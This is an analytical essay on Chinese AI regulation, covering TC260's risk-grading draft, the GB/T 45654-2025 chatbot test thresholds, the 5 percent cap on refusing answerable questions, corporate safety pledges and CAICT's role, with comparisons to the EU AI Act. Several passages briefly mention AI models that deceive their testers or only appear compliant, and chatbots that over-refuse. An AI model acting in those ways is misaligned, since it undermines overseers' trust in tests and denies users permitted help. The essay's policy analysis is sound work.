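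In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard with a method for grading risk on such grounds. A developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting (such as a hospital or a bank), its task (such as writing text or controlling a machine), and its capability and autonomy. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and chooses one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". The highest level applies to the whole application, so one with four low risks and one major risk is rated major.

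China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, which is the usual period.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly through lists of uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to transparency duties, and most other systems have very few duties of any kind. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for the most capable.

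Unlike the EU categories, the five Chinese levels so far have no legal consequences. China's binding tiers depend on a service's power to sway public opinion, which triggers the security assessment and algorithm filing under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. This test measures political reach more than danger to the individual user. An employer that uses a generative model to screen job applicants has a high-risk system in Europe. In China, the exemption for internal use covers the same employer, which mainly has to comply with privacy and labour law.

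Europe has also found tiers hard to apply without standards. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, the European Commission has proposed that the timing of the Act's remaining duties depend on when the supporting standards are ready, with 2028 as the final deadline.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a Chinese drug company runs a language model to summarise research papers for its own scientists. The Interim Measures do not apply, although the company must still obey the laws on data and personal information. The draft standard would probably put the tool in a low tier. EU rules would also impose few duties on the company, though the model's developer might have some.

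If the company offers the same model to the public as a chatbot, it will almost certainly need the security assessment and the filing. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a law firm's guide to these procedures, calls them the core regulatory requirements for such services. The company must also label the chatbot's output. In the EU, it would mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, so China treats an ordinary chatbot more seriously than the EU does.

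The model would keep all the duties of a public chatbot and gain others if it served as a medical adviser. China's 2022 rules on online medical care forbid software from replacing a doctor, and a product that diagnoses disease may need approval as a medical device. CAICT advises companies in medicine, finance and education to prefer running models on their own premises. In July 2026, TC260 began recruiting participants to draft a separate document on AI in healthcare. The EU would treat the adviser as high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Chinese and European systems are most alike in this area because both add AI duties to older medical rules.

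Grading risk by use makes sense for most harms, since a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more to a patient than to a chemist who will check it. It works less well when the danger lies in the model itself. The exemption for internal research applies no matter how capable a model is, yet an employee could use a very capable unreleased model to help design a weapon, or a thief could copy it. The draft standard's criterion of capability and autonomy could close this gap, but only if regulators attach duties to it.

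### What a chatbot provider has to pass

The main standard for public chatbots is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The table shows limits from CSET's translation of the standard, along with test sizes and refusal rates from the 2024 document.

| Stage | Requirement | Source |
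|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a data source | Reject the source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" | 2025 standard |
| After collecting | Check again, with the same 5 percent limit | 2025 standard |
| Test question bank | At least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, updated monthly | 2024 document |
| Output test | At least 90 percent of sampled answers free of those risks | Both |
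| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95 percent | 2024 document |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuse no more than 5 percent | 2024 document |

A provider first samples each data source, which may be a website, a supplier or an open dataset, and then filters everything it keeps before training. It needs consent for personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records. It must refuse to buy data that the seller cannot vouch for.

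Workers then label examples to teach the model useful skills and safe answers. The provider has to train and test these workers, and nobody may review their own labels in the same task. A reviewer must approve every safety label. For the other labels, the provider checks a sample from each batch and must discard the whole batch if it finds illegal content.

The output test is stricter in one way than "90 percent" sounds, because its questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard counts what the model itself produces, before any filter in the finished product. A model that fails one such question in ten may therefore fail far less often in ordinary use.

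However, because the score is an average, a model could give a bad answer to every question about one kind of risk and still pass comfortably. The 2024 document requires at least 50 questions on each risk in the categories of political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Fifty questions are only 2.5 percent of a bank of 2,000. A minimum score for each risk would fix this problem.

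The refusal rates express the policy of balance in numbers. The 5 percent cap prevents a cautious company from making its chatbot very safe by having it decline anything awkward. The standard requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to extract illegal content, and to answer everything else. In the 2024 document, the questions they should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture. Providers therefore have to train models to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than training them to refuse.

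The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so scoring 89 percent is not in itself illegal, whereas using personal information without a legal basis or skipping a required filing is. In practice, the standard is close to mandatory for a public chatbot because it is meant to support filing and testing. Providers have to submit a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and would struggle to prepare these if they ignored the standard. China Briefing notes that state-owned companies may also ask for conformity in tenders. Intermediaries reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan to prepare a filing.

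App stores add to the pressure on small developers, who may never deal with a regulator but depend on the stores for distribution. Xie and Zhao report that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told the developers that they lacked a licence required by China's rules on synthetic media.

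### The companies' commitments

The 31 risks mostly concern content, discrimination and people's rights. More advanced dangers, such as a model that deceives its testers, are left largely to industry self-discipline. CAICT drafted AI Safety Commitments and published them in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Twenty-two companies had signed them by January 2026, according to CAICT's report.

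In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under six headings: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. The other four signatories may have signed later, so they did not necessarily break a promise. Disclosure is weak evidence of compliance when companies choose their own examples. CAICT reports no outside audit of these examples and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

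CAICT led a second text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference that same month. It gives more attention to international cooperation and frontier risks. The closest foreign equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The six headings for disclosure in China include no commitment as definite as this, although a promise to stop would matter most for a dangerous model.

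CAICT's January report gives companies a fuller programme. Its framework of "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵) applies management and technical measures to the development, deployment and use of AI. For management, a company should write operating rules that its leaders approve, set up a specialist team and audit its own work. Developers should decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and CAICT cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. They should also attack their own models to find weaknesses and look for behaviour that only appears compliant. Before deployment, companies should test the whole system, including any outside data and safety filters, then keep monitoring it in use.

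Most of this advice is sensible but familiar, and the report is more interesting when it explains why companies fail to follow it. CAICT observes that AI safety usually belongs to one small business department, which cannot easily influence a large corporate group. Companies that build on someone else's model often know little about its data or design and can only add filters afterwards. CAICT also admits that China has no authoritative, unified safety test and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

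CAICT's own figures have this problem. Its AI Institute found that language models gave false or unfaithful output more than 10 percent of the time, and that models handling several media did so more than 30 percent of the time. The report does not name the models or describe the questions used. CAICT's estimate of 15 to 30 percent for safety problems in mainstream models, which the World Internet Conference carried in April 2026, has the same weakness.

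If the April figure means that models gave unsafe answers to 15 to 30 percent of test questions, they would fail the 90 percent requirement in the national standard. Yet hundreds of models have gone through the CAC's filing procedure. CAICT may have used harder questions, included many foreign models or counted something else.

### Who writes the tests

Companies help write the standards they have to meet. Of the 41 organisations that drafted the chatbot standard, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. They know what a developer can measure, but they also benefit from tests that their models already pass. There is little evidence that they weakened this standard. CSET found that the final version covers privacy and copyright in much more detail than an earlier draft. Still, large companies can afford detailed procedures more easily than small ones, so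 a demanding standard may suit them.

CAICT is not among the drafters of that standard, but it has a large role in others. MIIT's plan for its own AI standards committee places the secretariat at CAICT and includes safety governance in the committee's remit. CAICT also leads work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, and the alliance through which it published the commitments runs a safety benchmark. The stated goal of MIIT's 2024 guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）*, is to seize an early lead in the AI industry, alongside high-level security. CAICT therefore offers tests in a field that its supervising ministry wants to grow.

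CAICT's stake in testing is a conflict of interest even if it conducts every test honestly. Its endorsement has commercial value. In November 2026, for example, its AI Institute warned that some organisations were falsely using CAICT's name to sell assessments of AI data quality, according to The Paper's *个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026). CAICT could answer much of the criticism by publishing its methods and letting independent laboratories try to reproduce its results.

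Some standards are also easy to meet. The Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025), an association standard that CAICT drafted with China Mobile, Baidu, Huawei and others, lists robustness, fairness and transparency among the abilities to evaluate. For most items under these headings, the measure is whether the model "supports" them. A company could report that its model supports resistance to attacks without showing how often attacks succeed, although the standard lists attack success rate as a separate measure.

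Committees can usually revise standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, and defenders of this system say this lets standards keep up with technology. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law, while TC260's 2024 document appeared six months after the Interim Measures took effect. But an agency rule can be faster than a national standard. TC260's document took another 21 months to become a national standard in force, whereas the CAC took about four months to turn its draft rule on generative AI into a binding one. The 2025 association standard still cites a 2022 alliance specification for its security requirements.

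Speed is therefore a good reason to use short technical documents that regulators rely on in filing, but a weaker reason to use formal standards or pledges. Sanctions matter too. The chatbot standard has force because a provider must file before launching, while a company that breaks a frontier safety pledge risks little beyond embarrassment. China now relies most on pledges for the dangers that would be hardest to correct afterwards. TC260 could begin to change this without a new law by adding questions about biological weapons and deception to the test bank, with a separate pass mark for each topic.
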